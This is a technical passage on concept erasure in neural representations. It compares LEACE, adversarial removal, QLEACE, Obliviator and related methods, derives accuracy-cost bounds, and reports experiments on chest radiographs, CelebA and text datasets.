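Chest tubes were somewhat harder to recover. The test used RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest radiographs, and the attackers received the diagnosis along with the erased representation. Among CANDID-PTX patients with the same diagnosis, the best attackers detected a tube with an AUROC of 0.870 before LEACE and 0.771 after. An attacker limited to logistic regression fell from 0.822 to 0.606. The results for patients without pneumothorax are uncertain because each test set included only 34 images of them with a tube. Even so, the 95% interval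 for the best attackers after LEACE was 0.744 to 0.797, well above chance. If a hospital shared representations after LEACE, it would be protected mainly against recipients who fit linear models.

### Adversarial removal

One response is to include a nonlinear probe in the training process. Adversarial removal trains three parts together: an encoder that produces the representation, a head that predicts the task label, and an adversary that tries to predict the artifact. The objective is

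min over encoder and head, max over adversary, of L_task − λ·L_adversary.

L_task and L_adversary are the prediction errors of the head and the adversary, and λ sets how much weight the encoder's training gives to raising the adversary's error relative to lowering the head's. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2016) describes a common implementation, which puts a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. This layer leaves the representation unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass, so the training step that reduces the adversary's error also moves the encoder in a direction that increases it.

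The artifact can remain even if training ends with the adversary at chance, because the encoder only has to defeat the current adversary. It can do this, for instance, by moving the tube signal around faster than the adversary can adapt.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text classifiers with adversaries that predicted the writer's demographic attributes, and the adversaries ended at chance accuracy. A fresh classifier trained on each frozen encoder's output still predicted the attributes substantially better than chance. Stronger adversaries reduced this leakage but did not reliably remove it, and Elazar and Goldberg advised against relying on adversarial training for invariance.

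In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) questioned how much this leakage matters. The fresh classifier had done well on held-out examples from the same data sample, but it generalised poorly to new samples from the same domain or others. A classifier trained on the original, uncorrected network also failed to generalise. They concluded that the recovered information consisted of correlations specific to one data sample and would not bias the model's decisions on new text.

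This criticism is a good reason to test attackers on new data, but it seems unlikely to explain the results on CelebA and CANDID-PTX, where the attackers succeeded on people who appeared in neither the eraser's nor the attackers' training data. The attackers were not tested on images from a different source, so it is still unclear how well this kind of recovery transfers between hospitals.

An adversary can also fail because it is hard to train. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) trained an encoder with four hidden layers to hide gender in short biographies. Neural-network probes predicted gender from its output no better than chance, but a support vector machine, another kind of nonlinear classifier, reached around 80% accuracy. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the neural networks,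 those reached about the same accuracy, so the encoder had not removed the information.

Using several adversaries at once makes it harder for the encoder to exploit the weaknesses of any one. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*. In natural language inference, a model can often guess the relation between two sentences from the second alone, because of artifacts in how people wrote the examples. An ensemble of adversaries reduced this bias in the sentence representations more than a single adversary did, and the resulting models generalised better across 12 other datasets. The bias was harder to remove from larger representations, which benefited from more adversaries. This suggests that no fixed number of adversaries is enough in general.

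### Kernel and quadratic erasure

Another approach applies linear erasure to nonlinear features. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two representations, and it equals the inner product of a list of features, often a very long one, computed from each representation. For example, the features of a quadratic kernel include the squares and products of the coordinates. A linear predictor on those features is a nonlinear predictor on the original representation, so removing the artifact linearly from the features prevents all predictors of that type from recovering it. *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) extends R-LACE in this way.

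The erasure protects only against readers that use the chosen kernel. Suppose the representation is a single number x. With a tube, x is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Without one, x is 0 half the time, +√2 a quarter of the time and −√2 a quarter of the time. In both groups x averages 0 and x² averages 1, so an eraser that works on x and x² has nothing to remove. But checking whether |x| equals 1 identifies the tube every time.

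A kernel with richer features reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. After erasure, the feature vectors have the same average with and without the artifact, which is the condition LEACE imposes on the original representation. A nonlinear classifier applied to those features may still detect the artifact. According to Akbari and colleagues, linear erasure in the feature space guarantees independence only if the features are approximately normally distributed.

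QLEACE extends LEACE by equalising the covariances as well as the averages, which removes everything that a quadratic predictor could use. Quirke and Belrose (2025) derived it in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*. In the example with variances (1, 4) and (4, 1), the smallest such edit gives every coordinate a variance of 2.25. It multiplies x₁ by 1.5 and x₂ by 0.75 for images with a tube, and swaps these factors for the rest. This removes all information about the tube, because a normal distribution is fully determined by its average and covariance. In the example where x is ±1 with a tube, QLEACE would change nothing.

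QLEACE's edit depends on whether each image contains a tube, so, like Oracle LEACE, it can add information about the label to the data. Quirke and Belrose erased class information from image datasets, then trained networks on the result to see whether they could still learn the classes. LEACE consistently slowed learning. QLEACE slowed it in simple feedforward networks, but more sophisticated architectures learned to use the information the edit had added. Approximate versions of QLEACE avoided adding information, but on some datasets they worked like data augmentation, and networks learned faster than after LEACE.

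Label-dependent edits can have the same effect on chest radiographs. He and colleagues tested a published method for medical images that uses regression to subtract the average effect of the protected attribute. For a single binary attribute, this is the same edit as Oracle LEACE. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the edit raised the AUROC of neural-network attackers predicting chest tubes by 0.066 to 0.142 over the unedited representations.

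### FaRM and KRaM

FaRM and KRaM use a quantity from information theory, the coding rate. This is roughly the number of bits needed to store a set of vectors to within a given error ε. For n vectors with d coordinates, stacked as the columns of a matrix H, it is

R = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) HHᵀ).

The coding rate is low when the vectors cluster along a few directions and high when they spread over many. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022) introduced FaRM, which trains a network to raise the coding rate within each artifact group. This spreads out the representations of images that share a tube, so a classifier has less clustering to detect. KRaM replaces the separate groups with a matrix of similarities between artifact values, so it can also handle continuous attributes such as age.

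Since the formula depends on the vectors only through HHᵀ, two groups can have equally high rates and still differ in ways a nonlinear classifier can detect. In tests by Akbari and colleagues, FaRM and KRaM left gender and race partly recoverable. Both methods also reduced accuracy at predicting professions to near chance when applied to representations from the language model GPT-2.

### Obliviator

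Akbari and colleagues propose Obliviator, a method meant to make the representation fully statistically independent of the artifact. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which extends covariance to nonlinear functions. HSIC is the sum of squared covariances between pairs of smooth functions, one of the representation and one of the artifact. The first pair has the largest covariance, and each later pair has the largest covariance among functions orthogonal to the earlier ones. In the example with variances (1, 4) and (4, 1), a function shaped like x₂² − x₁² would covary strongly with the tube.

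These functions don't have to be found one by one. For n images, HSIC can be estimated as

(1/n²) · trace(KJLJ),

where K holds the similarity between every two representations, L holds the similarity between every two artifact values, and J subtracts the averages. The estimate is large when images with the same artifact value lie closer together than other images do. For a suitable choice of kernel, the true value is zero exactly when the representation and the artifact are independent.

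A representation that maps every image to the same point would also have an HSIC of zero, so the method needs some way to preserve useful information. Obliviator repeats two steps:

1. Train a small neural network e to produce a new representation r = e(hᵢ), where hᵢ is the output of the previous round. The training loss is HSIC(r, Z) − τ₁HSIC(r, h) − τ₂HSIC(r, hᵢ) − τ₃HSIC(r, Y), so it rewards low dependence on the artifact and high dependence on the original representation, the current input and the task label.
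2. Among functions of r that have zero covariance with the artifact, find those that covary most with h, hᵢ and Y. This is an eigenvalue problem with a direct solution. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

Without task labels, the terms involving Y drop out. With them, h and hᵢ are still useful, because HSIC adds many kinds of dependence into one number and the optimiser tends to sacrifice the weaker ones. A dependence that is only weakly visible in relation to Y may be easier to see in relation to h. The repetition also matters, because when Akbari and colleagues trained a single network on the same loss, with either one or four hidden layers, gender accuracy fell at first, then oscillated without reaching chance.

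### How much erasure costs

Akbari and colleagues measured accuracy on both the task and the attribute after each round of erasure, whereas erasure studies usually report only the final result. The resulting curve shows how much task accuracy the representation loses as the attribute is removed. To measure accuracy on the attribute, they trained three neural networks and seven support vector machines and reported the best of the ten. They used the biographies from the earlier experiments and two sets of tweets labelled by race on the basis of dialect. The tasks for the tweets were predicting sentiment and whether a tweet mentions another user.

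None of the earlier methods fully erased the attribute. With a fine-tuned BERT and task labels, the best of them left the attribute predictable at 12 points above chance for mentions, 13 for sentiment and 14 for the biographies. With a frozen BERT and no task labels, the gaps were 12, 9 and 8 points. Obliviator came close to chance on all three datasets and kept higher task accuracy at every level of erasure. By the end of the erasure process, a neural network with five hidden layers couldn't predict gender much better than chance even on its own training data, which is stronger evidence of erasure than a failure on test data.

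The last traces of gender took the longest to erase. On frozen BERT representations of the biographies, Obliviator needed 22 seconds to reduce gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to reduce it from 60% to chance. On a fine-tuned BERT, going from 63% to chance took about 4,200 of the 4,400 seconds. Stopping early may be reasonable for someone who only needs to make an attribute hard to detect.

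Erasing gender also narrowed the gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly. On frozen BERT, the root mean square of this gap across professions fell from 0.157 to 0.046.

The loss of task accuracy depends on the language model. GPT-2 kept about as much profession accuracy as BERT at each level of erasure, but LLaMA-3.2-1B and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept more. When Obliviator used profession labels, full erasure on DeepSeek caused only a mild loss. Akbari and colleagues infer that the loss reflects how a particular model encodes gender and profession and is not necessarily inherent in the link between them.

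The first part of that seems right, since the same biographies gave different curves for different models. It is less clear that capability explains the difference, because the comparison covers four models and the two that did better also have larger representations, with 2,048 and 4,096 coordinates against 768 for BERT and GPT-2. However good the model is, an association between the attribute and the task label limits how accurate task predictions can be once the representation is completely independent of the attribute.

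Another experiment varied that association directly, using tweets encoded by DeepMoji, an older text encoder. When the two dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, reducing race accuracy to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When one dialect made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

Unlike LEACE, Obliviator has no theorem guaranteeing that it succeeds. An HSIC of zero would imply independence, but training solves a difficult optimisation problem numerically and might not reach zero. Akbari and colleagues describe a guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

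### Reconstruction plus independence

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026), Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham address part of that problem with a simpler method. They still use HSIC to remove the artifact, but no longer use it to preserve everything else. They argue that high HSIC is not the same as high information. For instance, dividing r by a large number loses no information, but with a fixed kernel it pushes HSIC(r, h) towards zero. Obliviator normalises its representations, which helps with this case, but HSIC still depends on the kernel.

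The new method trains an encoder that produces r = e(h) and a decoder that tries to rebuild h from r and the artifact label. The loss is

average of ‖h − d(r, Z)‖² + λ·HSIC(r, Z).

The decoder receives the artifact label separately, so r doesn't have to include it. If the encoder drops anything else, the reconstruction gets worse. The method requires no task labels, and the trained encoder works on new images without artifact labels.

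The theoretical argument is short. Write I(h; r) for the information that r contains about h, and H(h | Z) for the uncertainty about h that remains once Z is known. If r is a function of h and is independent of Z, then

I(h; r) = H(h | Z) − H(h | r, Z).

The data determine the first term on the right. The second is zero if the decoder can rebuild h perfectly from r and Z. So if reconstruction is perfect and r is independent of Z, r contains no information about the artifact and as much information about h as any such representation can.

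In experiments, the method kept considerably more task accuracy than Obliviator at a similar level of erasure. The table shows approximate results on the biographies, where always guessing the more common gender is right 53.7% of the time. The range for Obliviator covers versions with and without profession labels.

| Language model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, reconstruction method |
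|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

These figures complicate the claim that erasure reduces accuracy less with better models. Obliviator's best result is higher on DeepSeek than on BERT, but its worst is lower. The figures also suggest that much of the accuracy lost with Obliviator was due to the method, since the new method avoided the loss on the same BERT representations. The new method's advantage was less consistent on the tweets. For mentions, it only matched the version of Obliviator that used task labels. Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for every method, so a typical run may do somewhat worse.

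The guarantee applies to a representation that meets both conditions, and training does not necessarily produce one. In one of two checks on how close they came, Simai and colleagues used other kinds of classifier to try to predict the erased attributes from the representations. On the biographies, these classifiers predicted gender with 54% to 57% accuracy. On the mention data, a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted race with 57.3% accuracy, about 7 points above chance.

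The second check was a statistical test of independence on held-out tweets, which compares the measured HSIC with its values after the race labels are shuffled. If the representations were independent of race, the test would still reject independence in about one sample out of 20. With 1,000 tweets per sample, it always rejected independence for the original representations and never for the erased ones. With 5,000, it rejected independence for the erased representations in 13 of 20 samples for mentions and 10 of 20 for sentiment. Some dependence therefore remains, though it takes thousands of examples to detect. Akbari and colleagues relied on classifiers to judge Obliviator's erasure, and a test like this might well find remaining dependence there too.

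The theory also assumes that the representation combines two independent ingredients, the artifact and everything else. Simai and colleagues tested cases where this is false, using artificial data generated from three independent numbers and an artifact that depended on the first number to varying degrees. Erasure still worked, in that a neural-network probe stayed near chance however strong the dependence was. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable, but the first became harder to recover as its link to the artifact grew. A collapsed lung in a chest radiograph is like that first number, because it is strongly associated with the tube. The only real data in these tests of Obliviator and the reconstruction method were text, so the tests don't show how much of the lung's signal would survive either method.

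## The accuracy cost when artifact and label are correlated

Part of the accuracy loss from erasure depends only on the data. Because pneumothorax is far more common among patients with a tube, a classifier whose predictions are independent of the tube must make some mistakes, however good the encoder and the eraser are.

### A lower bound on the error

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculated how many mistakes result. They were studying fairness, so sex or race took the place of the artifact. Let π₁ be the share of positive labels among examples with the artifact and π₀ the share among those without it. Suppose the classifier predicts "positive" at the same rate r in both groups.

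1. In a group where a share π is positive, false alarms minus misses equals r − π. False alarms plus misses, which is the error rate, is therefore at least |r − π|.
2. The error rates of the two groups then sum to at least |π₁ − r| + |r − π₀|.
3. Whatever the value of r, this is at least |π₁ − π₀|.

So

error with the artifact + error without it ≥ |π₁ − π₀|.

Any classifier that uses a representation fully independent of the artifact meets the equal-rate condition, so the bound applies to every method that fully erases the artifact. The bound also implies that at least one group has an error rate of at least half the difference. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) repeats this consequence and adopts equal error rates as an alternative goal, because a perfect classifier can meet it.

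In CANDID-PTX, 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one show a pneumothorax, so the error rates for the two groups must sum to at least 0.77, and one of them must be at least 39%. The minimum overall error is much lower, about 5.7%, because only 7.4% of the images show a tube. A classifier can reach that minimum by classifying every image without a tube correctly, which means predicting pneumothorax for 10.9% of them, and then predicting it for the same share of images with a tube. That allows about 155 positive predictions among the 1,423 images with a tube, of which 1,253 show a pneumothorax. Even if all 155 are correct, the classifier misses about 1,098 pneumothoraces, which is 5.7% of all images but 88% of the treated cases.

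For the Waterbirds training set, the difference is about 0.84, and the floor on overall error is about 22%, since roughly a quarter of the images have a water background. The test set is balanced, so its floor is zero and test accuracy doesn't measure this cost.

Partial independence allows lower error. If the rates of positive predictions differ by γ between the groups, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least |π₁ − π₀| − γ. Zhao and Gordon tested this on census records, predicting whether a person earned at least $50,000, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. Adversarial training cut the difference in positive predictions from 0.189 to 0.032, while overall error rose from 15.7% to 16.6%. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the difference only slightly further, to 0.028, and raised error to 20.1%.

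The bound probably did not cause these losses. The two groups' error rates already summed to 0.275 before any correction, well above the minimum of 0.197 that full independence would require. The last increase in error came with almost no gain in independence, so it looks more like a difficulty with adversarial training than a statistical necessity.

### An example with correlated label and artifact

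We can compute the cost exactly for the two-coordinate representation h = (c, a). As before, the label Y and the artifact Z each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, c = Y + unit noise, and a = Z. When the label and artifact were unrelated, LEACE returned (c, 0) and accuracy stayed at 84%. Now let Z equal Y in 90% of cases, and let the noise be normally distributed.

| Classifier | All examples | Z agrees with Y (90%) | Z disagrees with Y (10%) |
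|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier on h | 93.0% | 98.2% | 46.1% |
| Best classifier on c alone | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Best classifier after LEACE | 61.8% | 57.9% | 96.4% |
| Same, with LEACE fitted on balanced data | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

All these figures come from Φ(t), the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

The best classifier on h uses both coordinates. The log-odds of a positive label are 2c + ln(0.9/0.1)·a, or 2c + 2.20a, so the classifier predicts the sign of c + 1.10a. On average, c is 1 in the direction of the correct label. An artifact that agrees with the label adds 1.10 in that direction, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(2.10) = 98.2%. An artifact that disagrees subtracts 1.10, which lowers the probability to Φ(−0.10) = 46.1%. These cases occur 90% and 10% of the time, so overall accuracy is 93.0%. Without the artifact, the classifier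 uses only the sign of c, which is right with probability Φ(1) = 84.1% in every group.

LEACE does much worse than simply ignoring a. The average of YZ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the covariance between h and Z is (0.8, 1). The best linear probe for the artifact reads a alone, and LEACE subtracts a times (0.8, 1):

r(h) = (c − 0.8a, 0).

The core feature c covaries with the artifact Z only because both are correlated with the label Y. The eraser has no access to Y, so it removes this covariance like any other. After erasure, the artifact counts as evidence against the label it usually accompanies. When the artifact agrees with the label, the average signal drops from 1 to 0.2 and accuracy to Φ(0.2) = 57.9%. When it disagrees, the signal rises to 1.8 and accuracy to Φ(1.8) = 96.4%. Overall accuracy is 61.8%.

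A nonlinear head would not help here because only one number is left, and a positive label is more likely than a negative one exactly when that number is positive. Making the representation fully independent of the artifact would lower accuracy slightly further. Labels are positive for 90% of examples with the artifact and 10% of those without, and the two groups are equally large, so Zhao and Gordon's bound caps accuracy at 60%. LEACE gets slightly above that because it equalises only the groups' averages. Its classifier predicts "positive" for 52.5% of examples with the artifact and 47.5% of those without.

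An eraser fitted on balanced data subtracts only a, as before, and gives 84.1% accuracy even on the unbalanced data. So of the 31 points between 93.0% and 61.8%, about 9 came from the shortcut itself. The other 22 are lost by hiding what the label implies about the artifact.

After balanced erasure, a probe can still guess the artifact from c alone with 77% accuracy in the unbalanced data, by guessing the label. The eraser therefore fails if the artifact must be undecodable, but it is adequate if the classifier only has to stop using the artifact.

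### Why global and within-label guardedness conflict

He and colleagues prove that this choice is unavoidable for linear readers. Suppose the label and the artifact are binary and associated, and write β for π₁ − π₀. Let s be any weighted sum of the coordinates of the erased representation. Then the following can't all be true:

- The average of s is the same with and without the artifact, as global linear guardedness requires.
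- Among examples with the same label, the average of s is the same with and without the artifact.
- The average of s differs between the two labels, so that s is of some use for the task.

To prove this, let g₁ and g₀ be the average scores for positive and negative labels. Under the second condition, these averages are the same in both artifact groups, so a group with a share π of positive labels has an average score of g₀ + π(g₁ − g₀). The two groups' average scores therefore differ by β(g₁ − g₀). Global guardedness makes this difference zero. Since β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, which contradicts the third condition.

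A stronger eraser doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose the representation is fully independent of the artifact, and some score computed from it, linear or not, is also independent of the artifact within each label. Applying the same argument to any bounded function of the score shows that the score has the same distribution for both labels. A representation that is independent of the tube and still useful for diagnosis must therefore contain some information about the tube once the diagnosis is known.

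The proof also indicates where accuracy is lost. Suppose a linear score separates the two labels by the same distance d with and without the artifact. For the score's overall average to be the same with and without the artifact, the artifact has to lower the score by βd within each label. In the worked example, d is 2 and β is 0.8, and the artifact lowers c − 0.8a by 1.6 within each label. In CANDID-PTX, β is 0.77, so a treated pneumothorax scores only 0.23d above a healthy lung without a tube, while an untreated pneumothorax scores 1.77d above a healthy lung with one. The first kind of pair makes up 39% of all pairs of a positive and a negative image, and the second less than 1%, so AUROC falls overall.

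If the scores in each group are normally distributed with equal spread, one can estimate this loss before erasing anything. Let Δ be the separation between the labels in standard deviations. For pairs that follow the association, erasing the feature lowers AUROC from Φ(Δ/√2) to Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2), or from 0.92 to 0.61 in the worked example.

The theorem also applies to SPLINCE, the eraser with which Holstege and colleagues preserve the covariance with the label.

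### Erasing within each label

Since one of the two kinds of guardedness has to go, He and colleagues propose giving up the global one. Their eraser, task-conditional LEACE, removes the artifact's linear trace among examples with the same label and leaves alone whatever follows from the label itself. It has the same form as LEACE:

r(h) = h − W⁺Π_C W(h − μ).

W again whitens the representation. Π_C projects onto the directions along which h covaries with the artifact, computed separately for positive and negative examples. A binary label and artifact give at most two such directions. Fitting the map requires class and artifact labels, but applying it to a new image does not.

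Within each label in the worked example, c and a are unrelated, so only the second coordinate covaries with the artifact. The map returns (c, 0.4c), where 0.4c is the best linear estimate of a from c. A head on this output is right 84.1% of the time in every group, the same as with the balanced eraser. A probe can still predict the artifact from this output, but no better than from c alone.

### The test on chest radiographs

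He and colleagues tested both erasers on CANDID-PTX, aiming to let a hospital share representations for pneumothorax detection without disclosing who had a tube. The main encoder was again RAD-DINO, with 768 coordinates per image. They divided the patients into five folds and tested on each fold in turn. They used 80% of the remaining patients to fit the eraser and train the pneumothorax readers, and 20% to train the attackers, which try to detect tubes. No patient appeared in more than one of these roles within a fold. The readers and attackers were linear models and small neural networks trained on the erased representations, so they could adapt to the edit.

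| AUROC | Unedited | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear reader | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural-network reader | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, attacker sees only the representation | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear reader's AUROC by 0.176. As the theory predicts, most of that loss (73%) came from mixed pairs, in which one image shows a tube and the other doesn't. Before erasure, the linear reader separated treated pneumothoraces from clear images without a tube better than it separated untreated ones from those images (0.949 against 0.886). After LEACE, it separated the treated ones much less well than the untreated ones (0.614 against 0.808). The estimate made before erasure put the loss from mixed pairs at 0.146, somewhat above the measured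 0.128, because LEACE's guarantee held only approximately for new patients.

The neural-network reader lost only 0.021. In the worked example, LEACE left a single number, so no reader could recover the diagnosis, but a real representation has hundreds of other coordinates in which a nonlinear reader can find it again. LEACE had also hidden the association with tubes from linear readers without removing it, so the network recovered that too. Its pneumothorax score still ranked images with a tube above those without at an AUROC of 0.880, nearly what the true diagnosis would achieve.

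Task-conditional LEACE restored the linear reader to 0.865, recovering 76% of the loss, and left tubes about as detectable among patients with the same diagnosis as LEACE did. So most of LEACE's accuracy loss was unnecessary for hiding tubes among those patients. The extra erasure only made it harder to infer a tube from the diagnosis, which anyone who receives the diagnosis can do anyway. Two other encoders gave similar results, with linear losses of about 0.17 under LEACE and about 0.04 under the task-conditional version.

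### Why a probe at chance misses the leakage

The LEACE release would pass the usual check on an eraser. A linear probe for the tube, trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser, had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in every fold.

In the worked example, after LEACE, the artifact lowers c − 0.8a by 1.6 among examples with the same label. But examples with the artifact also have a positive label more often, which raises their average by 1.6. The two effects cancel, so a probe fitted to all the examples does not detect the artifact. Among examples with the same label, only the first effect remains, and ranking them by c − 0.8a, lowest first, detects the artifact with an AUROC of 0.87. The core feature c alone would give 0.5, so the eraser created this within-label dependence by mixing some of the artifact into c.

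A second common check compares the attacker with imputation from the diagnosis alone, which has an AUROC of 0.886 here. The attack on the LEACE representations reached 0.804, so the release passes this check as well. A score above 0.886 would have proved that the representation discloses more than the diagnosis, but a lower score doesn't prove that it discloses nothing more. Only about a fifth of the possible pairs of one image with a tube and one without share a diagnosis. An attacker can do well on those pairs and still have a mediocre overall score because erasure has disturbed the ranking of the others.

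He and colleagues therefore measure conditional leakage. They give the attacker the diagnosis, compute the AUROC for tubes separately among patients with and without pneumothorax, and average the two, weighted by the number of pairs. If the representation contained no information about tubes beyond what the diagnosis provides, every attacker would score 0.5. After LEACE, the score was 0.771. Overall AUROC would also be misleading for comparing the two erasers, since it is higher for the task-conditional one (0.857 against 0.804) although their conditional AUROCs are nearly equal.

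A conditional audit can still miss leakage. A result near 0.5 may only mean that the attacker was weak. The weighted average can also hide leakage in the smaller group, so one should look at each diagnosis separately.

Only part of the remaining leakage follows from the theorem. In a follow-up analysis, He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same representations that would be released, which removes the error from applying an eraser to new patients. With LEACE, a linear attacker then reached 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it. With task-conditional LEACE, the figures were 0.502 and 0.483, which is about chance. The theorem concerns the small difference between these two pairs of figures. Most of the 0.771 came from nonlinear attackers.

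### How far the result generalises

The radiograph result comes from one artifact, one diagnosis and one hospital. Only 170 images show a tube without a pneumothorax, so the task-conditional eraser had to estimate one of its two directions from about 100 examples in 768 dimensions. This is probably why a linear attacker did slightly better against it than against LEACE on new patients (0.624 versus 0.606). He and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and margins before the main experiment, but they had already explored the same radiographs.

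The results on CelebA are weaker. On average over the 85 attribute pairs, LEACE lowered linear readers' AUROC on mixed pairs by only 0.011 to 0.014, depending on the encoder, and the task-conditional version reduced this loss to 0.004 to 0.007. This improvement was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, so the hypothesis failed by the criteria set in advance.

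The average covers mostly weakly associated CelebA pairs, for which there is little accuracy loss to prevent. In the third of pairs with the strongest association, the method removed about two thirds of the loss. In the weakest third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it can delete two directions where LEACE deletes one. It seems reasonable to expect a benefit only when β is large, as with chest tubes.

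### Balancing the data before erasing

The alternative in the worked example was to break the association before fitting the eraser. One rarely has a balanced dataset to hand, but one can weight the examples of an unbalanced one. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, give an example with label y and artifact value z the weight

u(y, z) = P(Y = y)·P(Z = z) / P(Y = y, Z = z).

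In the weighted data, label and artifact are independent, and each is as common as before. In the worked example, cases where they agree get a weight of 0.56 and cases where they disagree get a weight of 5. The weighted covariance between c and the artifact is then zero, so LEACE removes only a.

For CANDID-PTX, the weights would be 0.19 for images with a pneumothorax and a tube, 1.52 for a pneumothorax without a tube, 0.94 for neither, and about 7 for a tube without a pneumothorax. The 170 images in that last group would then provide almost all the information about tubes in the weighted data. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the 1,423 images with a tube would have an effective sample size of about 243. Balancing is possible here, but the estimates would be noisy.

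LEACE fitted to data weighted to balance artifact and label is closely related to task-conditional LEACE. In the balanced data, the difference between the average representations with and without the artifact is a weighted mean of the differences within each label. Weighted LEACE removes this mean difference, while task-conditional LEACE removes the difference within each label. The two delete the same direction if the artifact shifts the representation in the same way for both labels. He and colleagues didn't test weighted LEACE, so how the two compare on radiographs is an open question.

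Makar and colleagues used the weights while training whole networks, and added a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy. This is the largest difference between the two artifact groups' averages for any function in a set of smooth functions of the representation, and it is zero only if the groups have the same distribution. They proved that, for linear models, the penalty does harm without the weights. When label and artifact are associated, the best classifier that ignores the artifact has a discrepancy above zero, so forcing the discrepancy to zero rules that classifier out. In the worked example, c is positive for 77% of examples with the artifact and 23% of those without.

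They tested this on chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, with pneumonia as the label and the patient's sex as the artifact. By leaving out most of the women without pneumonia, they built a training set in which 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not.

| Training method | AUROC, same association as in training | AUROC, balanced test data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
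| Independence penalty, no weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The penalty without weights made the network fairly stable across the two test sets, but it scored 0.10 lower than the full method on data like the training data. The weights account for most of the gain on that data, and the penalty accounts for most of the extra robustness. The figures average only five runs, and those for ordinary training were particularly uncertain, so the low value of 0.71 is weak evidence. The combination of weights and penalty again did best over 20 runs on a version of Waterbirds with gulls and warblers, especially when the association in the test data was far from the one in training.

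These weights require a label for the artifact. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need for one by using a part of the image that should be irrelevant. For Waterbirds, this is the border around the central patch. A separate model predicts the label from the border alone, and images get a higher weight when this model gives their true label a low probability. The classifier then trains on the weighted images, with a penalty for dependence on the border.

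Puli and colleagues point out that balancing isn't enough if a feature mixes the artifact with the core signal. Suppose the representation is the sum c + a. Even in balanced data, its sign is the best guess at the label. That guess is right 97.7% of the time when the artifact agrees with the label and 50% of the time when it doesn't, so accuracy still depends on how often the two agree. To address this, their penalty requires the representation and the label together to be independent of the artifact in the balanced data, which excludes mixed features like this one. The penalty can only help if the network has a purer feature to use instead.

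### How much of the loss was the shortcut's own

A drop in accuracy after a correction is not a problem if the lost accuracy came from the artifact. One can check this by testing the model where the artifact doesn't help, either on data where the artifact and label are associated differently or on images that all have the same artifact value. If accuracy drops in these tests too, and not only on data like the training set, the correction has also removed accuracy that didn't depend on the artifact.

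Puli and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment gave mostly favourable results. In their training data, 90% of birds appeared on the matching background, and in their test data, 90% appeared on the wrong one. Ordinary training gave 91% accuracy on held-out images with the original association and 66% on the reversed test set. Their method gave 85% and 83%. The 6 points lost on images with the original association seem to have come from the background, since the corrected classifier performs about equally well in both settings. But a classifier trained on balanced images reached 90% on the reversed test set, so the corrected classifier was 7 points below the accuracy achievable from the birds alone.

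Their radiograph experiment was less successful. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia images came from one collection and 90% of the healthy images from another, and one test set reversed these proportions. Accuracy on data like the training set fell from 89% to 75%, while accuracy on the reversed set rose from 37% to 61%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The remaining gap of 14 points between the two suggests that the classifier was still using traces of where an image came from.

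Whether a loss is avoidable also depends on which of Veitch and colleagues' conditions fits the data. If an invariant predictor must be independent of the artifact overall, ignoring the artifact entails the loss given by Zhao and Gordon's bound. If the predictor only needs to be independent of the artifact within each label, as for Waterbirds, it can ignore the artifact without incurring that loss.

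For the chest radiographs, the most informative comparison uses only images without a tube, because there the shortcut cannot separate sick from healthy. On these images, the linear reader's AUROC fell from 0.886 to 0.808 after LEACE, so LEACE made some of the signal from the lung itself unavailable to linear readers. Task-conditional LEACE reached 0.854, which is still 0.032 below the original. Correlation between the diagnosis and the tube can't easily explain this remaining loss, because task-conditional LEACE leaves that correlation in place. Estimation error may account for some of it, and the rest probably arises because the encoder represents tubes and collapsed lungs partly along the same directions.

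## Damage to legitimate features that overlap with the artifact
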